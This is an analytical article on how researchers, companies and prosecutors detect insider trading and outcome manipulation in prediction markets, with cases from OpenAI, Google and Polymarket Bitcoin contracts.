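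Mitts accepts this, calling the method "just a statistical screen" in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* and saying that he and Ofir do not know whether any given trader acquired information improperly. He also counts the detailed election models that some traders built in 2024 as nonpublic information. The study period includes that election, on which the French trader Théo made about $85 million. His edge, if he had one, came from polling. If the screen flagged his 11 accounts, their profits could make up more than half of the $143 million.

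Mitts and Ofir describe the $143 million as almost certainly a lower bound, because they counted only purchases, left out positions under $500 and could not detect traders who kept their bets small. Those omissions lower the total, but it also includes the profits of lucky winners and skilled analysts, so it could overstate what insiders earned.

### How much of the price move came before the news

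Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, starts from the market instead of the trader. The information leakage score is the share of a contract's total price move that happened before the public could have known the answer:

score = (price at the first public news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

Suppose a contract opens at 30 cents, trades at 65 cents when the first report appears and then pays $1. The price moved 35 of the eventual 70 cents before the news, so the score is 0.5. If it had stayed at 30 cents until the report, the score would be zero. A negative score means the price moved away from the eventual outcome.

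The formula is unreliable when the opening price is close to the final value. One contract asked whether the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be named in newly released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It opened at 94 cents and reached 99.6 before the assumed time of the news, which gives a score of 0.93 for a move of less than 6 cents. Nechepurenko therefore uses only contracts that open between 10 and 90 cents and whose final value is at least 5 cents from the opening price.

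**Dating the news.** The score also depends on when the news became public. Polymarket's oracle sometimes records a link to the evidence for an outcome, and the date of the linked article would be the ideal one to use. But contracts on politics, regulation and companies usually have no such link. For these, the alternatives are to search a worldwide news database or to have a language model search the web.

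In a pilot study, Nechepurenko assumed that the news came 24 hours before the contract settled, and compared 725 political, regulatory and corporate markets with 683 others, mostly on sports or on counts such as the number of posts. The comparison markets were supposed to show less leakage but had more positive scores. A football match ends shortly before its contract settles, but a government decision may have been public for days by then, so for those markets the assumed time often fell after the real news.

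Getting the date right can also change which traders look suspicious. A contract on whether the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak would be named in the Epstein files opened at 17 cents. His photograph became public on 18 December 2025, four days before the assumed date. Correcting the date raised the score only from 0.55 to 0.57, but it showed that eight of the 15 wallets that seemed to have bought early had bought after the photograph came out. One wallet accounted for 92.6 percent of Yes purchases before the release. Unlike a newly created insider account, it had traded in more than 5,000 markets since 2022.

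The price then fell from 53 to 22 cents and recovered within a day while traders argued over whether a photograph counted as a file. Traders in the Anthropic valuation market had a similar argument over the share count. Nechepurenko concludes that a score of 0.57 is not by itself evidence of informed trading.

Nechepurenko also compiled 32 markets from eight publicly reported episodes of suspected insider trading. None of the markets met the conditions for the original score, mainly because most were on whether something would happen by a certain date, as contracts on AI model releases usually are. For deadline contracts, Nechepurenko uses the price one minute before the public sees the event.

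The price of a deadline contract should fall as time passes and nothing happens, which complicates the score. Suppose a release contract runs for 30 days and opens at 50 cents, and the release is equally likely on each day that remains. After 20 days without a release, the fair price is about 20.6 cents. If the model then appears, the score is (0.206 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about −0.59, even though nobody traded on a leak or made a mistake. If an employee's purchases had lifted the price to 35 cents just before the release, the score would still be −0.30. Replacing the opening price in the numerator with the expected 20.6 cents would raise that score to about 0.29.

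*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applies the method to 12,708 Polymarket markets on military, corporate and regulatory events. Only 88 produced a score. Most of the others dropped out because a program could not identify from the wording what kind of event would settle them. The score stayed roughly the same in only 12 of the 88 when the assumed time of the event shifted slightly. Dating was a problem even with better tools, as two AI systems that searched separately for the date of the same event agreed in 26 of 45 markets.

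The typical leakage score was negative in every group that Nechepurenko examined. Adjusting for the normal decline in price brought the median for formal regulatory decisions since late 2024 from −0.21 to −0.02. The median for scheduled announcements in the same period stayed strongly negative, at −0.84, and the reason is unclear. Only one of the 32 markets with suspected insider trading had a usable score. That market, a contract on US approval of Bitcoin funds, scored 0.012, which indicates almost no leakage.

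The study is therefore better evidence of the method's limits than of how common leaks are. It provides even less evidence about AI, because only about six of the scored markets since late 2024 concerned company announcements of any kind. It also leaves out deadline contracts that resolved No, so the score would not capture an employee buying No shares because they know that a launch will slip.

### Testing an account's whole record

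Gomez-Cram and colleagues (2026) looked at traders' results over many events. According to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, written by one of the researchers, the data covered 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the test. For each account, the researchers kept the events, prices, bet sizes and timing as they were and randomly chose whether the account had bought or sold in each event. They did this 10,000 times and called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95 percent of the random versions.

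Suppose an account bets $100 at 50 cents in each of ten events. If it chose sides at random, it would win nine or more times in about 1.1 percent of simulations, so an account with nine wins would count as skilled. It would win eight or more times in about 5.5 percent, so an account with eight wins would just miss the cutoff.

The test classified 3.14 percent of accounts as skilled, but up to 5 percent of people trading at random would pass. The stronger evidence of skill is that 44 percent of these accounts qualified again on a separate set of events, when luck would give about 5 percent. The Jerusalem Post reports that the equivalent figure for mutual funds was about 10 percent. Large profits are a poor guide to whether a trader knows anything. The newspaper reports that only 12 percent of the accounts with the largest profits beat their random versions, and that about 60 percent of the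 lucky winners lost money on the separate events.

This test handles profit better than Mitts and Ofir's screen because it compares every account, winner or loser, with random versions of its own trading. But an account that trades in only one event can't pass. Flipping the direction of a single event gives only two possible results, so half of the simulations do as well as a trader who chose correctly, even if the price was 7 cents. Gomez-Cram and colleagues required at least ten events for their main analysis.

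They therefore used a separate rule to look for one-time insiders. It flags accounts that opened in the week before an event, traded only in that event, made a profit of at least $1,000 on at least $1,000 of volume, and stopped trading when it ended. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts with a median profit of $2,758. Their trades predicted the final outcome well, but this is partly circular because the rule excludes accounts that lost money. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders.

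The skill test and the leakage score can give different results for the same trades, because the skill test measures an account over many events and the leakage score measures a single market over its whole life. The skill test classified three accounts that bet on the capture of Venezuela's president as lucky winners, although one of them made the same profit that US prosecutors attribute to a soldier. The separate rule flagged all three. The leakage score could not help resolve this disagreement, because all twelve Venezuela contracts on Nechepurenko's list were worded too ambiguously for the program to classify.

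A contract on US forces entering Iran by the end of April 2026 shows a different conflict. American forces carried out a rescue mission there on 3 April, but most traders thought it did not count, and the price fell almost to zero. The oracle later ruled that the mission counted. The skill test treats the No buyers' losses as a lack of skill, although the buyers had reacted sensibly to ambiguous rules. Nechepurenko calculates a leakage score of +0.113 using the mission as the event and −0.331 using the price an hour before settlement.

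Neither measure can separate inside knowledge from skill. Someone who studies basketball injury reports and an engineer who trades on ten of their employer's launches could both pass the skill test. Sports, politics and crypto make up about 89 percent of the trading volume in Gomez-Cram's data, and Nechepurenko argues that the researchers should test each subject separately. Until someone does, the 3.14 percent figure is weak evidence about traders in AI markets.

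### Long-shot wallets and the traders who copy them

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026) focuses on long shots, which it defines as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. It sorts the 12,355 wallets behind 78,496 such bets into 556 "Orcas", 3,278 "Whales", 760 "Bots" and 7,761 "Small Fish". Orcas, the likely insiders, bet on only one or two types of market and win at least 75 percent of their long shots. Whales are wealthy, frequent traders, and Bots appear to be at least partly automated.

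The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that Orcas earned an average return of 132 percent, while Whales lost 2 percent and Bots 1 percent. Most of that gap follows from how Orcas are defined. Someone who places equal bets at 35 cents and wins 75 percent of them gets back $2.14 for each dollar (0.75 / 0.35), a return of 114 percent, and lower prices would give a higher return. Any group chosen for winning so often at such prices would therefore earn about 132 percent, whether through inside knowledge, research or luck.

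Luck could produce many such wallets. A person who makes one long-shot bet and wins has a success rate of 100 percent and has bet on only one type of market. Schneier (2026), in *Insider Betting on Polymarket*, quotes the collective's finding that 14 percent of long shots across the exchange win. At that rate, if 1,000 uninformed people each placed one such bet, about 140 would meet both conditions.

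More than half of Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account, which doesn't follow from the definition of an Orca. This timing fits a person who joined to use a particular piece of information, but it also fits someone who joined because an event was in the news.

An earlier result from the same group is better evidence of informed trading. In April 2026 the group, which calls itself ACDC, reported that 52 percent of long shots (bets at 35 cents or less) on military markets had won, compared with 25 percent in politics. This count includes losing bets as well as winning ones. If prices were accurate, at most 35 percent of such bets should win. But many of the bets concerned the same few conflicts, so a handful of surprises could have produced much of the difference.

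Around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, Orcas bought first, and Whales and Bots then took the same side. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective considers this consistent with professional traders watching the blockchain for wallets that seem to belong to insiders and copying their trades. The professionals could also have been reacting to the same rumours or to the rising price. Although Orcas had the highest returns, Whales and Bots made most of the profit.

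Copying weakens one of the main tests for informed trading, which is whether a price holds after the buying stops. Suppose that, without copying, the price is still high a day later after 80 percent of informed moves and 40 percent of uninformed ones, so a price that holds is twice as likely after an informed move. If copiers raise those figures to 90 and 60 percent, it is only 1.5 times as likely. A manipulator could exploit this by opening a new wallet, making one large purchase in a thin AI market and letting the copiers support the price.

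Copiers also distort the other measures. A bot that copies an insider's trade an hour before the news makes a large, profitable, one-sided bet at a suspicious time, so Mitts and Ofir's screen may flag it although it used only public data. Its purchases also raise the leakage score and can make one leak look like many people knowing the answer independently. A bot that copies good traders often enough could pass the skill test.

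### How often a flag is right

If informed trading is rare, even an accurate screen will be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are informed, and a screen catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 informed cases and 495 uninformed ones, so about 85 percent of its flags would be wrong.

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 90 |
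| Not informed | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Of the 585 flagged cases, 90 are informed, or about 15 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. If informed trading were more common, at 10 percent of cases, 67 percent of the flags would be correct even with the original false alarm rate. A flag is therefore stronger evidence of informed trading in a market where many people know the answer, such as one on a launch date just before the launch, than in a market on a benchmark several months away.

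A second screen helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Applied to the 585 flagged cases, an independent screen with the same accuracy would keep 81 informed cases and about 25 others, so 77 percent of the cases it kept would be informed. But the existing methods share many mistakes. The methods of Mitts and Ofir and of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, and the rule for new accounts from Gomez-Cram and colleagues, all favour winners. A lucky newcomer with one large bet can therefore satisfy all three, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence than it seems.

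Nobody knows the error rates of these screens, because there are too few proven cases to test them on. Nechepurenko estimates that 10 to 30 cases are clear enough to use, and that it would take about 14 to distinguish a screen that catches 70 percent of insiders from one that does no better than chance. Some suspected cases are doubtful too. Nechepurenko's list includes the contract on Nicolae Ciucă in the Romanian election, where almost all the volume was probably wash trading.

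Nechepurenko suggests innocent explanations for the 1,950 new accounts. Some may belong to people drawn in by a famous event, users collecting promotional rewards, or regular traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy. The same explanations could apply to the 16 new accounts that bet on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia.

### What the screens miss

| Method | What it examines | Smallest case it includes | How the result affects selection |
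|---|---|---|---|
| Mitts and Ofir | One wallet in one market | $500 position | Profit is one of five signals |
| Leakage score for deadline contracts | One market | $50,000 of volume | Contract must resolve Yes |
| Skill test | One account over many events | Ten events | Profit must beat random versions |
| Rule for new accounts | One account in one event | $1,000 of volume | Profit must be at least $1,000 |
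| Anti-Corruption Data Collective | A wallet's long-shot bets | $2,500 bet | At least 75 percent of long shots must win |

Because these tests require a trader to win, they exclude most people who buy only to move a price. The trader who lost $6.88 million supporting Mitt Romney's odds in 2012 would not have been classed as an Orca or a suspicious new account, and the skill test would have counted the account as a loser. The leakage score is negative if a manipulator pushes a price away from the truth and it stays there until the news, but it is also often negative when a deadline contract declines normally.

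Searches that test for profit also miss insiders who lose money. The Google DeepMind employee in the earlier illustration, who bet on a launch date that slipped, would have traded on inside information but met none of the tests for profit.

**Insiders who bet small.** An insider who bets $400 on a contract is below every minimum bet in the table, and one who spreads $4,000 over ten wallets is hard to find unless an investigator can link the wallets through their funding. Many AI markets are too small for the leakage score, because Polymarket's public index often has no trade history for markets with less than $50,000 of volume. In early November, five of the eight contracts on Anthropic's valuation were below that level.

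**Skill and inside knowledge.** None of the methods can distinguish a member of a model's launch team from an outsider who noticed the new model's name in the company's public documentation if both win after betting late, on one side, and more than usual.

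## Inside information at AI companies

An investigator has to learn what traders had seen before buying to distinguish an employee who used inside information from an outsider who did good research. A company's access logs can help show what an employee saw, and a dated list of public clues can help show what an outsider could have seen. Journalists and prosecutors have looked for such evidence in two cases, one at OpenAI and one at Google.

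### Who learns AI news early

A launch involves many people outside the company that built the model, and they learn different things.

| Who | What they may learn before the public | Contracts it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff and contractors | Test scores, missed targets | Rankings, release dates |
| Launch, legal and marketing staff | The planned date, the name, the price | Release dates, company announcements |
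| Outside testers | That a near-final version exists, and how good it is | Rankings, release dates |
| Cloud companies that will sell the model | The day their own service must be ready | Release dates |
| Chip suppliers | The size and timing of orders | Company valuations |
| Launch customers, who try the model early and appear in the announcement | A rough date, and results on their own work | Release dates, rankings |
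| Journalists under embargo, who promise to publish nothing before a set hour | The exact hour and the text of the announcement | Release dates |
| Officials who test models before release | Test results, and whether the government objects | Release dates, government decisions |
| Auditors, bankers and lawyers | Accounts, plans for a share sale | Valuations, IPO dates |

Earlier knowledge can be worth more even when it is less certain. Suppose a release contract trades at 40 cents three weeks before its deadline. A researcher knows that the company plans to launch in time, but also that such plans slip three times in ten. A Yes share is worth 70 cents to the researcher, who expects to make 75 percent. Two days before the launch, a journalist receives the announcement and is 98 percent sure. By then hints have lifted the price to 85 cents, so the journalist expects to make only about 15 percent.

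The researcher is also harder to catch. Most insider-trading screens give more weight to winning bets placed shortly before the news, but the researcher buys three weeks early and loses three bets in ten.

Outside testers usually know that a model exists without knowing when it will come out. In November 2024, artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a web page that let anyone use it, in protest at how the company had treated them. OpenAI released Sora to the public 13 days later. The artists had known that a working version existed before traders learned it from the protest.

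Government testers may know things about a model's release that most of the lab's staff do not. In 2024, US and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. An official who learns that the government will object to a model has information about its release date that even the launch team lacks.

A lab can dismiss only its own employees. An engineer at a cloud company is bound by that company's rules, and that company holds the records of what the engineer saw. Accountants are in a similar position. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, September 2026) describes a case in which the suspect worked for an outside auditor rather than for the companies the contracts were about.

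### The dismissal at OpenAI

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, after an internal investigation OpenAI concluded that the employee had misused the information, and it did not name the person. The company did not disclose the trades either, so outsiders cannot tell which contract the employee traded, how much the employee made or whether the bets moved a price.

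Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, that flagged 77 Polymarket positions in 60 wallets as possible insider trades on OpenAI events. The bets concerned the release dates of Sora, GPT-5 and other products, as well as Sam Altman's job as chief executive. Wired listed the main criteria as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet, but gave no exact cut-offs, so nobody else can repeat the screen or count how many ordinary accounts would meet it.

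The 60 wallets held 77 flagged positions, so at least 43 had only one. Those wallets could belong to people who each learned a single secret, or to newcomers who opened an account because OpenAI was in the news.

VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that 13 newly created wallets bet more than $309,000, an average of about $24,000 each, in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. One insider may have split a large order among the wallets, or several colleagues may have bet separately. Outsiders may also have acted on a rumour or copied the first wallet.

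Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was weeks away from releasing a browser. But that story gave readers no particular reason to buy on 20 October rather than on a day in September, so the timing of the cluster is better evidence of a leak than its size.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many new wallets bet against a launch in the same hours, which the reports leave out. If 13 new wallets had appeared and each had picked a side by tossing a coin, the chance of all 13 being right would have been 1 in 8,192. If 20 had appeared, the chance of at least 13 being right would have been about 13 percent. A researcher could count the wallets from Polymarket's trade records. Even a lopsided count would rule out only chance and not a rumour, which would also put most newcomers on the same side.

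The evidence about Altman's job is weaker. After OpenAI's board removed him on 17 November 2023, a new wallet bet heavily on his return, made more than $16,000 and then stopped trading. But the press reported within a day of his removal that investors wanted him back, and on 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Anyone following the news could have made the same bet. Inside information may not have helped much, because the board appointed a different interim chief executive on the night of 19 November, two days before the company announced Altman's return.

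Nobody has publicly connected any of the 60 wallets to an OpenAI employee, and the person whom OpenAI dismissed may own none of them.

### Public clues before a launch

Companies often reveal a launch before they announce it. There were public clues before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. On 24 July The Verge reported that the model would arrive in early August. At about the same time, users of LMArena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models, found new models that they suspected were versions of GPT-5. On 6 August OpenAI announced a livestream for the next morning and spelled the word with a 5. Hours before the event, the software platform GitHub published a post describing the new models and then took it down.

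Comparing the time of a trade with these dates is a simple test for suspicious trading. Someone who bet on 25 July that the release would come in August could have relied on the news, and someone who bought after the livestream announcement had even clearer public evidence. A large bet placed on 20 July on a release in the first week of August would be much harder to explain without a leak. The published accounts of the flagged GPT-5 positions omit the trade times, so they do not allow this comparison.

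Technical clues are less familiar to most traders and can move a price without any news story. Suppose a new model's name appears in a company's public code in 60 percent of the months in which the company launches a model and in 20 percent of other months. Finding the name then triples the odds of a launch. If the contract trades at 20 cents, its fair price becomes about 43 cents. The first person to notice can still buy at 20, and on a price chart this informed dissent would look the same as trading on a leak.

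Code repositories usually record when each change appeared, so an investigator can check whether a public clue came before the trade. Finding such a clue afterwards isn't enough, because big AI companies leave so many traces that a determined search will turn up something before almost any date, including dates on which nothing launched. A clue explains a trade well only if it would have persuaded someone who did not yet know the outcome. An employee who knows the launch date could also wait for a public clue before buying, to have an innocent explanation.

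### The Google search-rankings case

In a case involving Google, prosecutors have tied an employee's access to internal data to particular bets. The contracts were about search trends, not AI. Every December Google publishes its Year in Search, which ranks what people looked up that year, and in October 2025 Polymarket opened contracts on who would top the list of people.

On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan alleges that he used confidential data to bet $2,754,092 from an account called AlphaRaccoon and made about $1.2 million. The CFTC filed a civil case on the same day. In September 2026 Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the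 charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

**The bets.** Spagnuolo allegedly opened Google's internal data on 15 October 2025 and placed his first bets the next day. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the complaint's figures for four large bets, all on No. All four won, and the last column gives the profit calculated from each stake and price.

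| Bet on No | Stake | Average price of No | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori first | $937,688 | 85¢ | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV first | $613,587 | 56¢ | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump first | $509,149 | 90¢ | about $57,000 |
| Donald Trump in the top five | $171,612 | 66¢ | about $88,000 |

The account mostly bought outcomes that traders already considered more likely than not. Prosecutors describe it as betting on outcomes that the market thought unlikely, but that description is a poor fit for these four bets, which made up 81 percent of the money. The percentages in the complaint must be prices for No, because if Censori's 85 percent had been the price of Yes, that bet alone would have made more than $5 million.

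The four wins are weak evidence of inside knowledge. At these average prices, the chance that none of the three people came first was about 31 percent. With the top-five bet included, someone without inside knowledge would have won all four about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because the account bought on different days at different prices.

The timing of a much smaller bet is more revealing. The account had first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar to come top. On 27 November Spagnuolo allegedly checked the data again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. About three hours later, according to ARY News' *Google Engineer Charged in $1.2M D4vd Insider Bet*, he put $381.12 on d4vd at a price near zero. At 1 cent a share, that stake would have paid about $38,000. A bet placed at a random moment in the week before the results came out would have had a less than 2 percent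 chance of falling in the three hours after that check.

The change of mind also shows that inside information can go out of date. Lamar led in the October data, and an employee who bet on him and never checked again would have lost.

Edelstein (2026), in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case*, reports that Google accidentally published the list five to six hours early on 4 December, then took it down. Anyone who found the page could have bet using lawfully obtained information. A purchase during those hours would therefore be weak evidence against an employee, but the d4vd bet was placed a week earlier.

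Users on Discord and X noticed AlphaRaccoon's success and guessed that the trader was a Google insider. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* (2026) notes that their suspicion came before the government's investigation and, according to the CFTC, informed it. The username then disappeared from the account, leaving only a string of characters, but the trades stayed on the blockchain.

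After the contracts paid out, the account sent about $5 million in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency to another wallet. The money then allegedly passed through a series of exchanges and a service that hides wallet addresses. But in November, before the results, the same wallet had sent about $149,980 through an exchange service to an account at a cryptocurrency payment processor. Spagnuolo had opened that account in his own name with his Italian identity card, and the later attempts at concealment could not remove this link. Edelstein adds that Spagnuolo's LinkedIn profile credits him with creating BitIodine, an early open-source tool for analysing Bitcoin transactions.

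Investigators followed blockchain records to a payment processor, which had the customer's name, and Google's records showed what that customer had viewed and when. Without Google's records, the trades could have been the work of a Google employee who was merely lucky or clever. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) notes that the complaint draws heavily on Google's documents and staff.

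Some insider screens would have missed the account. Spagnuolo allegedly opened it in May 2024, well over a year before these contracts existed, so a screen for brand-new wallets would not have flagged it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's screen for long shots excludes all five bets described here, because the four large ones cost too much per share and the d4vd bet was too small. The people who spotted AlphaRaccoon noticed it because it kept being right about one company.

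ARY News reports that prosecutors described the data as restricted to a limited number of employees, while Google told reporters that Spagnuolo had used a tool "available to all employees", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Both may be true if the tool was open to everyone but few people knew that it held the rankings. If only a handful of people have access, a sharp price move leaves few suspects. If any employee can look, a leak is more likely, but proof that a trader worked at Google is weak evidence by itself that they used the data.

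### What company rules forbid

OpenAI told its staff that they may not use its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets", Gizmodo reports. In a public statement about Spagnuolo, Google called using confidential information to place bets a serious breach of its policies. Prosecutors say he had certified that he understood several of Google's confidentiality and ethics policies. The policies they cite are general and don't single out prediction markets as OpenAI's wording does.

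Both companies' statements prohibit using confidential information, which is narrower than a ban on betting. An employee who bets on the company's next launch can claim to have relied on public code, and the company then has to show that the employee saw something confidential and acted on it. A ban on trading any contract about the employer would be easier to enforce, because the company would only have to connect the account to the employee. But it would also stop employees from trading on honest analysis of public information.

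Even a complete ban on AI staff trading contracts that name their employer would leave a gap in ranking contracts. An OpenAI engineer who knows that a strong model will come out next week could buy No on Google or Anthropic leading the ranking, and the contract's title would not mention OpenAI. A good rule for AI staff therefore has to cover any contract whose outcome the company's plans could affect, including contracts on its competitors.

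US securities rules require listed companies to disclose whether they have an insider trading policy and to file a copy with their annual reports. The requirement concerns trading in the company's own securities, so a policy can satisfy it without mentioning event contracts. The law firm Sidley says many corporate policies omit them. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises companies to define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches, platform rankings and regulatory developments, all of which can determine how an AI contract settles.

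Debevoise also advises companies to log who opens sensitive data and to review unusual access shortly before a planned release. Logs are most useful when few people need the information. If 5,000 employees open a launch page in the final week, the company has 5,000 suspects and needs a second clue, such as the payment account in Spagnuolo's case.

Sidley reported in June 2026 that a leading platform would require some users to verify their employer before trading in markets with a higher risk of insider trading or manipulation. Ordinary identity checks don't show where the account holder works. The new check would, but an employee's friend would still pass it.

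### When an employee thinks the public is wrong

Some employees may want to trade because they believe the public misjudges a model. They may find it hard to separate their general expertise from inside information. A researcher may have formed a general view over years of work that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do, and may also have seen last week's test results. A bet is informed dissent if it rests on the general view, but not if it relies on the test results, which are inside information.

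A bet communicates beliefs about capabilities better than beliefs about safety. An engineer who thinks a coming model will beat its rivals can buy a contract on a benchmark ranking, which will resolve within weeks. Contracts on safety usually depend on what a company or government does, so a model can stay on sale even if it is dangerous, or go offline for political reasons even if it is harmless.

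Suppose a contract on whether a company will withdraw its new model within 30 days trades at 5 cents, and a safety tester at the company puts the chance at 20 percent. The tester buys 2,000 shares at an average of 7 cents, spending $140 for an expected payout of $400, and the price rises to 9 cents. The public sees the price nearly double but learns nothing about the fault in the model. Four times out of five, the company does not withdraw the model, the tester loses the $140, and people who remember the jump conclude that the buyer was wrong.

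A public disclosure can describe the test, the result and the conditions under which the model failed. Other researchers can try to repeat the test, and the company has to respond to something specific. Disclosure is riskier for the employee than betting, since they may lose their job or face a lawsuit. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risks, and several signed anonymously. California has since passed a law that protects some employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but a bet on Polymarket does not count as such a report.

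The financial incentives also discourage public disclosure. In Kyle's model, an insider earns most by trading quietly and moving the price only part of the way to its true value. An employee trading on a safety problem profits if it stays secret until the purchases are complete and then becomes public. If the employee later speaks out, readers have reason to wonder whether the warning was meant to raise the price. An employee who has never traded on the matter avoids that suspicion.

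Staking money can make an opinion more credible, but only if people know who staked it. If a safety researcher publicly bets a month's salary that the company will delay a model, outsiders learn something about the researcher's confidence. If the same bet came from an anonymous wallet, they couldn't tell whether it was an attempt to embarrass the company. Employees who disagree with the public on general grounds can instead publish a forecast and their reasons under their own names, for example on Metaculus, where no money is at stake. They would still have to leave out confidential information, which may be why they are so confident.

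## Traders who can influence the outcome

An informed trader usually turns out to be right, and the price usually holds after the buying stops. Both can also be true of a trader who can bring the event about. Suppose a release manager at an AI company bets that a model will miss its deadline and then postpones the launch. The manager wins the bet, the price never falls back, and a screen that favours winners would count the bet as well informed. But the manager could forecast the company's plans no better than colleagues could. The price moved because the manager had the power to delay the launch, and without the bet the model might have come out on time.

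### When it pays to act

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled this problem for the markets that companies such as Hewlett-Packard and Google ran among their own staff. A typical contract would pay if a project finished on time. In the model, each trader has an opinion and some private information, takes a position, and can then spend effort to make the event more or less likely. Each trader's effort, m, adds to the logarithm of the odds, so an effort of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Extra effort becomes steadily more expensive, and a trader stops when

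marginal cost of m = (π − p) / A

where π is the probability the trader puts on the event, p is the price and A measures how much the trader dislikes risk. Someone who agrees with the price holds no position and does nothing. Someone who thinks the price is too low buys and then works for the event, and someone who thinks it is too high bets against the event and works against it.

Much of this effort cancels out. Suppose the price is 30 percent and two equally cautious traders end up believing 50 and 15.5 percent. If marginal cost rises in proportion to effort, they push in opposite directions in proportion to their gaps from the price, 20 and 14.5 points, so 29 of the 34.5 units of effort have no net effect. The optimist pushes harder because a given effort changes a probability most when that probability is close to one half. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with two such traders the net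 effect always favours the less likely outcome.

The price in this model is still the correct probability of the event, given all traders' information and their efforts to influence the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect this to fail under other assumptions about risk. Even where it holds, a reader cannot tell from the price how much of the probability comes from the project itself and how much from interference by people who bet on it.

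Traders on opposite sides of a market on an AI launch are unlikely to cancel out each other's influence on the outcome. An outsider who holds Yes shares cannot speed up the release, while one engineer inside the company may be able to delay it. Delaying a launch is also easier than speeding it up, because a single objection can stall it, but finishing a model takes many people. The risk that a trader will influence the outcome is therefore greater for bets against a launch than for bets on it.

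Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, studied markets in which some of the people who decide the outcome might not trade. Prices still reflect what the traders know if some of these people are unlikely to trade, but if all of them probably will, they effectively collude and the price reflects little.

Suppose a contract on a release by 30 June trades at 80 cents, the company plans to launch on 28 June, and the true chance of missing the deadline is 20 percent. An engineer buys 10,000 No shares at 20 cents, for $2,000. At that price, the bet gains nothing on average. If the engineer then reports a doubtful fault that takes three days to check, the chance of missing the deadline rises to 95 percent and the shares are worth $9,500.

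The engineer also has something to lose. With a 2 percent chance that the company finds out, and a loss of $200,000 in pay and reputation if it does, the expected cost is $4,000. More generally, acting pays when

number of shares × increase in the probability of winning > personal cost of acting

The gain here is 10,000 × $0.75, or $7,500, so the engineer comes out $3,500 ahead. With fewer than about 5,300 shares, acting would not pay. The company may lose millions from the delay, but the engineer's calculation does not include that loss.

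Every trader in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model interferes a little, because the first small effort has almost no downside. In practice, even a small act risks dismissal, so only people with large enough positions have a reason to interfere. Some AI contracts are big enough for such positions. The *Google Gemini Parlay* page on Polymarket Explorer, a third-party site that copies Polymarket's data, lists $1.21 million of volume for a contract on whether a Claude Mythos model would come out by 9 June 2026, and $796,000 for the one that expired a day later.

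### Bitcoin contracts that settle in five minutes

A launch delay can have an innocent explanation, and each delay happens only once, so it is hard to show that a trader caused it. The best evidence of outcome manipulation comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which repeat often enough to check for a pattern. Holders can win by trading Bitcoin in the last seconds before a contract closes to push Bitcoin's price their way.

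Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before and after the contract opened on 12 February 2026. The late burst of orders appeared only after the launch, and it was larger where it could change the result. In the 6 percent of contracts that were close to even ten seconds before the end, the jump in net orders was about 3.9 times as large as in the rest.

The researchers then looked for individual contracts that someone had probably manipulated. They divided the net orders in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second figure earlier in the same five minutes, and flagged the top tenth, 1,613 contracts with a ratio of at least 16. This measure uses neither price nor result, so it avoids the circularity of screens that select winners. Traders gave one side at least a 90 percent chance in many of these contracts. When the late orders went against that side, it lost 34 percent of the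 time, compared with 1 percent in ordinary contracts.

These orders do not look like a market maker buying Bitcoin to hedge contracts it had sold, although that would also push the price. A contract at 95 cents barely responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so there is almost nothing to hedge. A hedger would also buy gradually as its exposure grew, whereas these orders came in one burst at the end.

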